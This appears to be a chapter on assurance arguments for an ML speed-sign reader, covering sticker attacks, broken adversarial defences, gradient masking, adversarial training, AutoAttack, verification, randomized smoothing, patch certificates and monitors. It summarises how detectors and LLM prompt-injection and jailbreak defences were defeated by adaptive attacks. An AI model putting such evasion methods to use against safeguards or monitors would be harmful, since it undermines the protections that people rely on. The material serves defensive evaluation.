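The author has to break provision 5.1.2-2 into refutable claims to use it in the tree. The provision covers attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, and each needs at least one claim.

| Sub-claim for the sign reader | Related ETSI provisions | Pass mark in any of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers evasion, poisoning and backdoors. | 5.1.3-1 | Yes or no, from the records |
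| Stickers within the stated limits make the reader overstate the limit on at most 1 sign in 100. | 5.1.2-2, 5.2.5-1 | None |
| Altered signs that customers' cars photograph do not teach the reader to overstate limits. | 5.2.1-4.1 | None |
| No outside data or software has planted a backdoor in the reader. | 5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-3 | None |
| The file in the car is the one that the team tested. | 5.2.1-2, 5.2.4-1.2 | Yes or no, by comparing cryptographic hashes |
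| Given an image that shows no speed limit, the reader reports none. | 5.1.2-2 | None |
| If the reader stops working, the cruise control switches to the map in time. | 5.1.2-2 | None |

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If the file in the car has the same hash as the file the team tested, the car holds the tested file. A match is strong evidence for the fifth sub-claim but no evidence for the fourth, because a file with a backdoor also has a valid hash.

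Five of the seven sub-claims have no pass mark, so the author has to derive one for each from G1, which allows 10 overstated limits per 100,000 signs. For example, with invented numbers, the author might allow 1 for stickers, 1 for poisoning and backdoors together, and 1 for unexpected inputs and failures of the reader together. That leaves 7 for natural variation, or about 1 in 14,000. The team would need about 43,000 signs without an overstated limit, instead of 30,000, to support that rate with the same confidence as the original road test.

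This calculation makes the thresholds consistent, but not all of them can be measured. A team can test stickers on 1,000 signs, but it has no comparable way to count how often poisoning will succeed, because that depends on whether anyone tries and how skilled they are. The allowance of 1 in 100,000 for poisoning and backdoors is therefore a target, and the author needs separate arguments to show that the sign reader meets it.

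### Compliance as evidence

Suppose two companies follow every "shall" requirement in EN 304 223 except 5.1.2-2, which assessors cannot yet judge consistently. Both keep audit trails, check their data and test whether stickers on signs fool their sign readers. The stickers fool one company's reader on 1 sign in 200 and the other's on 1 in 3. The two compliance files could still look almost identical, so a reviewer can't use them to decide which reader to trust.

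How much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that a reviewer initially gives G3 a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also, in invented numbers, that 90% of companies with resistant readers could show full compliance with the other provisions, as could 75% of companies with weak ones. Then:

P(G3 true | compliant) = 0.90 × 0.5 / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 55%

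P(G3 true | not compliant) = 0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

Compliance barely raises the reviewer's confidence, while failing to comply lowers it much more. The exact figures depend on the invented percentages, but the pattern holds whenever most companies comply, whether or not their products are resistant. A compliance certificate placed directly under G3 as its solution is therefore weak evidence.

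The certificate is more useful elsewhere in the tree. Version control and hashes can show that the sticker report describes the model in the car. The author can attach this evidence at an assurance claim point on the link between the report and G3, where it supports confidence in the report. Some provisions also restrict what an attacker can do. ETSI requires separate, access-controlled development environments and measures to protect training data against unauthorised access. Evidence of these controls directly supports the better claim's assumption that the attacker cannot reach the company's training data, but it does not cover altered signs that customers' cars photograph.

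There are also good reasons to require compliance from every supplier even if it does not make the model more resistant to attack. The phishing data from Apruzzese's team suggest that many real attackers use simple methods, and the ordinary controls in EN 304 223 may stop more of them than a better-trained model would. Logs and a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities also give a company a chance to learn of a new sticker attack before many people use it. But someone attacking the sign reader needs only a printer and access to a road sign, and most of the controls in the standard protect computers and data that this attacker never touches.

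## How much weight an attack test can carry

The sticker test is the evidence that could separate a resistant sign reader from a weak one, but it is easy to read too much into a good result. Suppose, in invented numbers, that testers pick 1,000 signs at random, search for a working sticker for each and find one for 6 of them. Those 6 successes are firm, because anyone can print the stickers, check that they stay within the permitted changes and hold them up to the camera. The other 994 signs are less clear. Either no working sticker exists for them or the testers searched badly. The test therefore gives only one side of the answer:

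share of signs the testers fooled ≤ share of signs for which a working sticker exists

For the same reason, the robust accuracy of 99.4% is an upper bound on the reader's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a critic can refute that with a single working attack.

Testing more signs with the same attack method, even 100,000 of them, would give the team a very precise success rate for that method but no information about better ones. Using several different methods helps more, provided the team counts a sign as a failure if any of them succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 7 signs in 1,000 and another on 6, each result is below the threshold of 1 in 100. If they succeed on different signs, the total is 13, which is above the threshold.

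### The record of broken defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for spotting adversarial examples and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. Their first attack tailored to this detector failed, and it still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their loss function was poorly suited to the search, replaced it, and then evaded the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly good.

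*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on the attack's search failing rather than on real resistance. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using existing techniques, Tramèr's team still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences it tested. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. A common mistake among the inventors was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing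 it to suit the new one.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences meant to stop people from making a language model produce harmful content or follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. Researchers usually test such defences on fixed lists of known attacks or with generic, low-effort searches. Nasr's team instead fitted its attacks to each defence and spent considerable resources on them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

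| Study | Defences | How the researchers chose them | Original claims that stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | The first seven papers to propose detectors | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | All those at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each idea | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | Recent defences that cover a range of techniques | 0 |

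The last row is less relevant to the sign reader than the others. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone attacking a language model can usually submit any text, and that people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. For the sign reader, a sticker has a maximum size, and reading a 30 as a 70 is plainly wrong. But the same paper describes even resistance to small pixel changes as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

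### Masked gradients

The gradients that most published attacks use show, for each colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the model's loss. The attack moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats:

x_next = trim to budget( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

Here α is the size of the step. This procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), often runs for hundreds of steps.

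A defence masks its gradients when it makes a gradient-based search for adversarial examples stall even though such examples still exist. Athalye's team found three causes. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable slope. Some add randomness, so a gradient from one run misleads the attacker about the next. Others pass the image through such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. Very confident predictions can also mask gradients, because the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

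One of the nine defences replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its inventors combined this coding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. But images that fooled a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. That should have cast doubt on the white-box result, since an attacker who knows everything about a model ought to do better than one using examples borrowed from another. Athalye and colleagues kept the coding when they ran the model but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the coding achieves about 50%, so adding the coding made the model less accurate under attack.

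Athalye's team and Carlini's group both list checks that reveal such faults. Any test report that relies on gradients should include these:

| Check | Result if the attack is working properly |
|---|---|
| Compare many small steps with one large step | Many small steps succeed more often |
| Compare with attacks that do not use gradients, and with examples transferred from another model | The gradient attack succeeds more often |
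| Remove the limit on the size of the change | The attack always succeeds |
| Raise the limit gradually | The success rate rises with it |
| Try thousands of random changes | They find almost nothing that the gradient attack missed |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same |
| Attack a similar model without the defence | The attack succeeds easily |

For the sign reader, the team can remove the limit on sticker size and let the sticker cover the whole face. An attacker could then print a different sign, so the attack should succeed on every sign below 70, the highest speed limit on the reader's list. If it succeeds on only 70% of them, the search is faulty, and its low success rate with small stickers is weak evidence that the reader resists attack. Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one. Carlini and colleagues warn that completely ineffective defences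 probably exist that would satisfy every item on their list.

### Adversarial training

The two claims that Athalye's team could not refute both came from forms of adversarial training, which means training on correctly labelled adversarial examples. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the average *worst-case* loss:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of loss( h_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

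Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developers approximate it. For each batch of images, they hold the parameters fixed, run PGD to find a damaging change for each image, and then adjust the parameters so that the model labels the changed images correctly. In the next round, they run PGD on the updated model to find new weaknesses.

Adversarial training doesn't work by hiding gradients. Attacks on an adversarially trained model succeed some of the time, as they should, and the success rate levels off. The inventors of the best-known version also ran all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye's team recommends. Their claim held up partly because it was modest. They reported about 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a later, stronger test reduced this only to 44%. *Laundering AI Authority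 with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the method as empirically robust, but notes that training scales poorly with model size and that the protection does not carry over to other threat models.

The sign reader's developers therefore need to include stickers in the inner maximisation and search it effectively. Tramèr's team found that several defences combining adversarial training with another idea were weaker than adversarial training alone, because the added idea had made the attack used in training less effective. Testers should also not rely on the attack that the developers trained with, since the model may have learned to defeat that particular attack.

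### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers often tested their own defences with poorly tuned attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One of these uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that ignores the overall scale of the model's scores, so an overconfident model's tiny gradients don't stall the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random changes and needs only the model's output scores, so it is useful when gradients are masked.

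Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than those papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench* (2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy anyone had demonstrated for it. Where the second figure is lower, another attack has reduced the model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for leaving out undefended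 models, which readers need to see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy.

Like any test with small pixel changes, AutoAttack gives G3 almost no support. It also runs the same attacks on every model, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this claim by having language models try to break published defences without human help. The system that did best on real defences broke 21% of them. It used models from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of what an automated attacker can do now, and an assurance author should not treat the need for human skill as a lasting protection.

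### Grading a test report

A reviewer who receives a clean report needs to estimate how likely a reader that does *not* meet G3 would have been to pass the same test. Asking the following questions in order helps with that estimate.

1. Did the testers know as much as the attacker in the claim? The better claim gives the attacker the model's parameters and training data. If the testers had neither, they tested an easier claim, and the reviewer can stop there.

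2. Did they design the attack for this reader? Athalye's team count an attack as adaptive only if the attacker constructs it after the defence is complete. If the developers change the defence in response to the test, they need another adaptive attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's Gemini models, makes the same point for language models: fixed attacks give a baseline but miss what a resourceful attacker would do next.

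3. How much effort did they make? The number of attack steps is a poor measure. Croce and Hein found that the loss in standard PGD levels off after a few steps, so a thousand steps may achieve no more than fifty. A better sign is a log of each idea the testers had about why the defence might fail, what they tried and what happened, including the failures. The report should also contain the checks for masked gradients.

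4. Who ran the test? Developers have spent months trying to make the reader work and may give up early when an attack fails. Tramèr's team contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences, and all but one, who did not reply, accepted that the attacks worked. Outsiders had found, with familiar tools, what the inventors had missed.

5. How long has the defence been open to challenge, and could anyone really challenge it? Two years of silence mean little if nobody else had the model. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code. Carlini's group report that Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

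Two invented reports on the sign reader show how far the answers can differ:

```
                REPORT A                  REPORT B
Knowledge       Parameters                Parameters, training data

and training code
Adaptive        No: sticker patterns      Yes: stickers fitted to
                from published papers     this version
Effort          Two days, one method,     Six weeks, several methods,
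                no gradient checks        all checks, full log
Testers         The developers            Outside specialists
Open to         No                        Three months, with a reward
challenge                                 for a working sticker

Share of broken readers
that would pass       90%                       20%
```

The company would have to pause its weekly retraining to obtain report B, because otherwise the outsiders would be testing a version no longer in use on the road. The two percentages at the bottom are judgements, and no formula derives them from the answers. But a reviewer who has to write down a number and give reasons for it will find it harder to accept report A just because it is long.

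### The arithmetic of a passed test

Suppose that before reading either report, the reviewer gives G3 a probability of 0.2 of being true. This starting figure is the prior. Suppose also that a reader that meets G3 always passes. Then:

P(G3 true | passed test A) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22

P(G3 true | passed test B) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

In a group of 100 companies where 20 have readers that meet G3, all 20 pass test A, but so do 72 of the other 80, so only 20 of the 92 that pass meet G3. All 20 also pass test B, along with only 16 of the other 80, so 20 of the 36 that pass meet G3. Report A is almost worthless as support for G3. Report B is good evidence, but a reviewer who accepts it should still think the claim has a 44% chance of being false. That is too high for a claim about injuries, so the author will also need support that doesn't depend on the testers' skill, such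 as a robustness certificate or the check against the map.

A second strong test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If its misses are independent of the first test's, it passes about 3 of the 16 remaining weak readers, and the probability rises to 0.86. If the second team repeats the same attack, all 16 pass and the probability stays at 0.56. Most pairs of teams fall between these two cases, because they read the same papers and start from the same tools.

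The result also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior that G3 is true | After passing test A | After passing test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

### Where the prior could come from

The obvious source is the four studies of broken defences, in which 2 of 44 original claims held up, or about 5%. That would put the sign reader in the top row of the table, where G3 is more likely false than true even with the strong test.

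A developer could object that these defences are a biased sample, because researchers may choose targets that look weak and failed attacks are harder to publish. Both would make defences look worse than they are. The objection has some force, but less than it first seems to, because Athalye's team took every defence at the conference that met their criteria, and Tramèr's team say that they reported on all the defences they had initially selected, whatever the result. However, Tramèr's team chose only one defence for each idea, which favours novelty and leaves out the many small variations on adversarial training. Nicholas Carlini is also an author of all four studies, and few companies will face, or be able to hire, attackers as practised as his co-authors. This suggests that an ordinary team would have passed many of the broken claims, even though they were false.

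Croce and Hein's 49 models are a less selective sample, and many of them use adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 36 of them, or 73%, by no more than 10 percentage points. That figure is generous because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, some inventors never supplied their models, and a claim counts as sound even if it is 10 points too high. One of the 49 models reached its reported accuracy under AutoAttack.

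So the prior should depend on what the developers built and what they claim for it. It should be near 5% for a new kind of detector and much higher for a well-understood method with a modest claim. The sign reader's prior is hard to set. Even if its developers use adversarial training, G3 requires it to resist stickers on 99 signs in 100, while the adversarially trained model whose claim stood was right on fewer than half of the attacked images. This comparison is only a rough guide, because stickers are a different kind of attack.

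The thirteen defences from 2020 offer a rough check on the invented 0.2. Nearly all had passed adaptive tests run by their inventors. If those tests were as good as test B, each defence would have had a 56% chance of being sound, and the chance of all thirteen turning out broken would be about 1 in 38,000. Even if they were only as good as test A, it would be about 4%. The calculation treats the thirteen as independent random draws, which they were not. Still, it suggests that inventors' tests of their own defences deserve a weak grade, and that 0.2 is too high for a new type of defence.

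The author should record the chosen prior and the reason for it at the assurance claim point on the link between the sticker report and G3. A reviewer who thinks 0.05 is fairer can then redo the calculation and check whether the rest of the tree still holds.

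## From a robustness certificate to a claim about the system

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a model's output at a given input. It removes one doubt that hangs over the sticker report, because a cleverer attacker cannot find an adversarial example that does not exist. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that also have a certificate of a stated size. For one model, one budget and one set of test images:

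certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the best possible attacker ≤ robust accuracy in an attack test

Robustness certificates come mainly from formal verification, which analyses the network's calculations, and randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and relies on statistics. Both methods produce a statement about pixel values in an image. Supporting a claim about a car requires much more argument.

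### Formal verification

Most calculations in a neural network are linear, meaning that they only multiply by constants and add. Units called ReLUs usually sit between them, turning negative numbers into zero and leaving other numbers unchanged. To certify a photograph of a 30 sign, a verifier searches the images within the budget for one that the network labels differently. If it proves that there is none, the photograph is certified. Since G3 concerns only overstated limits, the team could restrict the search to images that the network labels 40 or above.

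*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for such searches. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes it, the solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily and then repairing the disagreement. Where repairs are not enough, it splits the ReLU into two cases, positive input and negative input, and examines both. A network with 300 ReLUs could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, but the solver often needs to split only a few ReLUs.

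The original test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 186 verification tasks for these networks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

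The best of these tools rely on bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Take an invented network with one input x and two scores:

score for 30 = max(0, x)

score for 70 = max(0, x/2)

The score for 30 is x and the score for 70 is x/2. If the attacker can set x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the score for 30 is at least 0.4 and the score for 70 is at most 0.3, which certifies the label 30. If x can range from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for 30 may be as low as 0.1 and the score for 70 as high as 0.45, so the method gives no certificate. The score for 30 is still always higher, because any positive x is larger than its half. The method misses this because it bounds each score separately, although both depend on the same x.

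Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by bounding each score with a linear function of the input. Another remedy is branch and bound, which cuts the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately. Cutting the range above at 0.19, 0.37 and 0.73 gives four pieces, and in each of them the lowest score for 30 is above the highest score for 70. For large images, the tools usually split on whether selected ReLUs are active or inactive, instead of splitting the input.

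The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the competition's main track by proof or counterexample. The largest network takes 150,528 colour values, as many as the sign reader, and has 138 million parameters. However, some of its 18 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, so the network's size is little indication of how useful the proofs are. The competition also includes German traffic signs, but only three photographs for each of three networks. That is enough to compare tools but far too few to judge a sign reader.

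Certified accuracy on a full test set is a better guide. Ladner and colleagues list these results for networks that their developers trained to be easy to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
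| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The undecided images matter to a reviewer because they leave the wider network's accuracy against the best possible attacker somewhere between 60.3% and 74.6%. Only more computing time can narrow that range.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and reports the most frequent label, without analysing the network itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can move the image before that label can change. The paper uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each colour value. The proof for only two possible labels, 30 and 70, is as follows.

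1. Let p be the probability that the network answers 30 on a noisy copy of the original image x, and suppose that p is above 1/2.
2. The attacker adds a change δ. Its length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, and the smoothed reader still answers 30 if the network does so on more than half of them.
3. Nobody knows how the network behaves on every noisy image, so consider the worst network that still answers 30 with probability p around x. The shift makes images on the far side from δ rarer and images in the direction of δ more common. The worst network therefore answers 30 only on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
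4. Only the position z along the direction of δ now matters. Around x, z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below u. If the boundary is at z = t, then Φ(t/σ) = p, so t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).
5. After the attack, the mean of z is ‖δ‖. The probability of the answer 30 falls to Φ((t − ‖δ‖)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
6. This stays above 1/2 as long as the expression inside the outer Φ is positive, which gives the certified radius:

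‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

With more than two labels, the formula still holds if p is above 1/2, because all the wrong labels can be treated as one. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, since the real network could be the worst one in step 3.

The software cannot calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound. In the main experiments, Cohen's team used 100 noisy copies to guess the label and another 100,000 to bound p, with an error probability α of 0.001. The resulting 99.9% confidence describes the sampling procedure. If the team certified the same photograph many times with fresh noise, at most 1 run in 1,000, on average, would yield a radius that is too large. The remaining 0.1% is not the chance that an attack within the radius will work, because a valid certificate rules out every such attack on the smoothed reader.

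The error applies to each image separately, so certifying 2,000 signs could produce about two false certificates on average. That rate is well below G3's threshold of 1 in 100 but far too high for a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The team can choose a smaller α, since α hardly affected certified accuracy in Cohen's experiments.

### What a radius of 1.16 covers

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the sign reader's 224 × 224 colour image, each of the 150,528 values can move by

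1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

This is less than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Covering the usual research budget of 8/255 per value would require a radius of about 12.

Now let the attacker cover 50 × 50 pixels with a sticker that shifts every colour value by 0.5. The sticker takes up about 5% of the image, which is within the 10% limit of the better claim if the sign fills the image. It changes 7,500 values, so its length is

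√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43.3

That is 37 times the certified radius. At the same strength, a change that stays inside the radius could cover only one pixel.

Better sampling cannot close this gap. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies were classified as 30, the lower bound on p would be about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.8σ. To reach 43.3, σ would have to be more than 11 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no sign would be legible under that much noise. Accuracy suffers at much lower noise levels too. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen's team certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.0, using models with clean accuracy of 67% and 57% respectively. These figures are from 2019, but a sticker still changes an image by far more than a small radius covers.

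### Certificates for stickers

A certificate against stickers has to limit the area of the change and leave its strength free. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does this for any classifier by covering parts of the image. It uses a set of square masks, placed so that at least one of them completely hides any single patch up to a stated size. The software runs the classifier under each mask in turn:

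- If all the labels agree, it reports that label.
- If some differ from the majority, it keeps each dissenting mask in place and adds every other mask as a second one. If a dissenting label survives all the second masks, the software reports it.
- If no dissenting label survives, it reports the majority label.

To certify a photograph, the team runs the classifier on the unaltered sign under every mask and every pair of masks. If the label is right each time, no patch of the stated size can change the result. One mask must hide the patch, and the image then looks the same as the unaltered sign under that mask. The classifier therefore gives the right label under that mask, and still does when the software adds a second. If another mask produces a wrong label, the software rejects it in the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the right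 label.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested this method on 2,000 German traffic signs, with one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. They used 36 masks, so each certificate took 666 runs of the classifier. A normally trained network reached 99.2% clean accuracy, but the method certified only 4.8% of the signs. For a smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. A mask over the centre hides the digits, so a 30, a 50 and an 80 look the same.

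The researchers then trained the network on signs covered with random pairs of the same masks, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7%, compared with 96.1% for the normally trained network. Under an actual patch attack, the defended network got 85.7% of the signs right. That attack targeted the network without its defence, so it was not adaptive, and the accuracy against the best patch is between 60.0% and 85.7%. The study is a preprint, and the team trained each network only once.

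This research usually uses small patches. *CertMask* (2025) uses patches of 1% to 3% of the pixels on ImageNet. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports certifying 29.9% to 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96 pixels. But that work concerns "top-k" certificates, which in general only guarantee that the right label stays among the model's k best guesses, and a cruise control needs the single best guess to be right.

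The better claim allows any number of stickers on up to 10% of the sign. The guarantee would fail for even two small stickers in opposite corners, because no single mask hides both. A single square sticker covering 10% of the image would need much larger masks. On the 128 × 128 images that Saxena's team used, a 6 × 6 grid would need masks 54 pixels wide, and two of them could hide up to 36% of the picture. So the existing certificates fall short of G3 both in the stickers they cover and in the share of signs they certify.

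### From the certificate to the car

Suppose that the author had a certificate with the right budget. Five steps would still separate it from the claim about harm:

```
CERTIFICATE  On a known share of test images, no change
             within the budget alters the reading.
   |   1  from test images to the signs that cars meet
   |   2  from changed numbers to printed stickers
   |   3  from exact arithmetic to the car's computer
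   |   4  from one frame to a whole approach
   |   5  from a wrong reading to an injury
   v
CLAIM        Stickers do not make the car injure anyone.
```

A certificate applies to only one photograph, so a claim about the signs on the road needs a sampling argument. If the team draws 300 signs at random from the roads and certifies all of them, the share of signs without a certificate is probably below 1 in 100, by the same calculation as for the road test. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, warns that nobody can perfectly describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any measured rate is an approximation.

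An attacker who knows the reader's parameters can work out which signs are weak and put stickers only on those. The earlier estimate that attacks add 1 in 100,000 to the error rate assumed that attackers pick signs without this knowledge. If they alter 1 sign in 1,000 and choose only weak ones, cars will misread 1 in 1,000, ten times what G1 allows. G1 could therefore be false even if G3 is true, so the tree needs either a much stricter G3 or a second safeguard.

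The patch certificate assumes that nothing outside the patch changes. On a real road, a bright printed sticker can make the camera's automatic exposure darken the rest of the sign. A sticker near the edge can make the sign-finding software frame the sign differently, which shifts every pixel that the sign reader receives. Saxena's study used only digital patches, so its results do not address these effects.

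Some researchers certify robustness to physical changes directly, but only over tiny ranges. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits, so how well a proof applies to real sheared digits depends on how realistic the generated images are.

Many robustness proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference is a security problem. They could efficiently find inputs that violated the robustness a verifier had certified for a trained network. They also built networks designed to make another type of verifier return false results. An honest developer is unlikely to produce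 such a network by accident, but a malicious supplier could.

One protection against rounding errors is to require a margin. If a proof shows that the score for 30 beats every higher limit by at least 0.01, and the team can show that rounding never changes a score difference by more than 0.001, the result still holds after rounding. A proven margin of 0.0001 would be too small. As with the sticker test, the team has to certify the version installed in the car. A smoothed reader also needs more computation to leave fewer images unanswered. When Cohen's team used 100 noisy copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and the software declined to answer on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it declined on only 1%, but each prediction needed 100 times as many runs of the network.

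The verifier is also software and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported result for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The second-placed tool, which two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. A count of zero is weak evidence that a tool is correct, because the organisers do not know the right answer for most tasks and notice an error only when tools disagree. One of their long-term goals is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the author can run two verifiers with different designs and attach the results at the assurance claim point on the certificate.

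The better claim concerns the reading that the car acts on over its whole approach to a sign, so the value of per-frame certificates depends on the rule that combines the frames. Suppose that the sign reader sees a sign in ten frames and the cruise control adopts the majority reading. If seven of the frames have certificates, the attacker can control at most three, so the majority is right whatever the sticker looks like, even though the same sticker appears in every frame. If the cruise control adopts the latest reading, only the last frame's certificate matters. If a single high reading is enough to raise the speed, every frame needs a certificate.

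**Injury.** A certificate rules out harmless changes of label as well as dangerous ones. Like the better claim, it does not cover a sign that the sign-finding software misses. In Burton's causal model, a property of an input triggers a weakness in the machine learning model, which then produces an error. The error becomes a system failure only if later processing does not catch it. The argument's author can use that later processing to make up for some of what the certificate lacks.

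### Monitors and contracts

A monitor watches for errors or unusual conditions while the car is driving. Burton's examples include checking whether an output is plausible, repeating a calculation by a different method and suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs. A learned monitor can itself be attacked, and Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined. A fixed rule that compares the reading with the map gives the attacker much less to exploit.

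To connect the parts, Burton and others recommend a contract for each one. A contract lists assumptions A about the inputs and the surroundings, and guarantees G that the component gives when those assumptions hold. For a component M:

for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

This is assume-guarantee reasoning. An author can chain two components if the guarantees of one establish the assumptions of the next. For the invented car, the contracts might read:

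```
SIGN FINDER
Assumes      Nobody has covered or removed the sign.
Guarantees   The image contains the whole sign, centred.

The sign reader is guaranteed to read a sign correctly if the sign has a certificate. This guarantee assumes that the image contains the whole sign, centred, with at most one sticker, small enough for one mask to hide.

CRUISE CONTROL
Assumes      The reading or the map's limit is not too high.
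Guarantees   The car keeps to the lower of the two.
```

Writing the contracts down reveals two gaps in the argument. The car keeps to the limit at a certified sign even if the map is wrong, but at any other sign the argument depends entirely on the map, and a clever attacker will choose one of those signs. The sign finder's guarantee must also hold for signs with stickers on them, so the team needs to include the sign finder in its sticker test.

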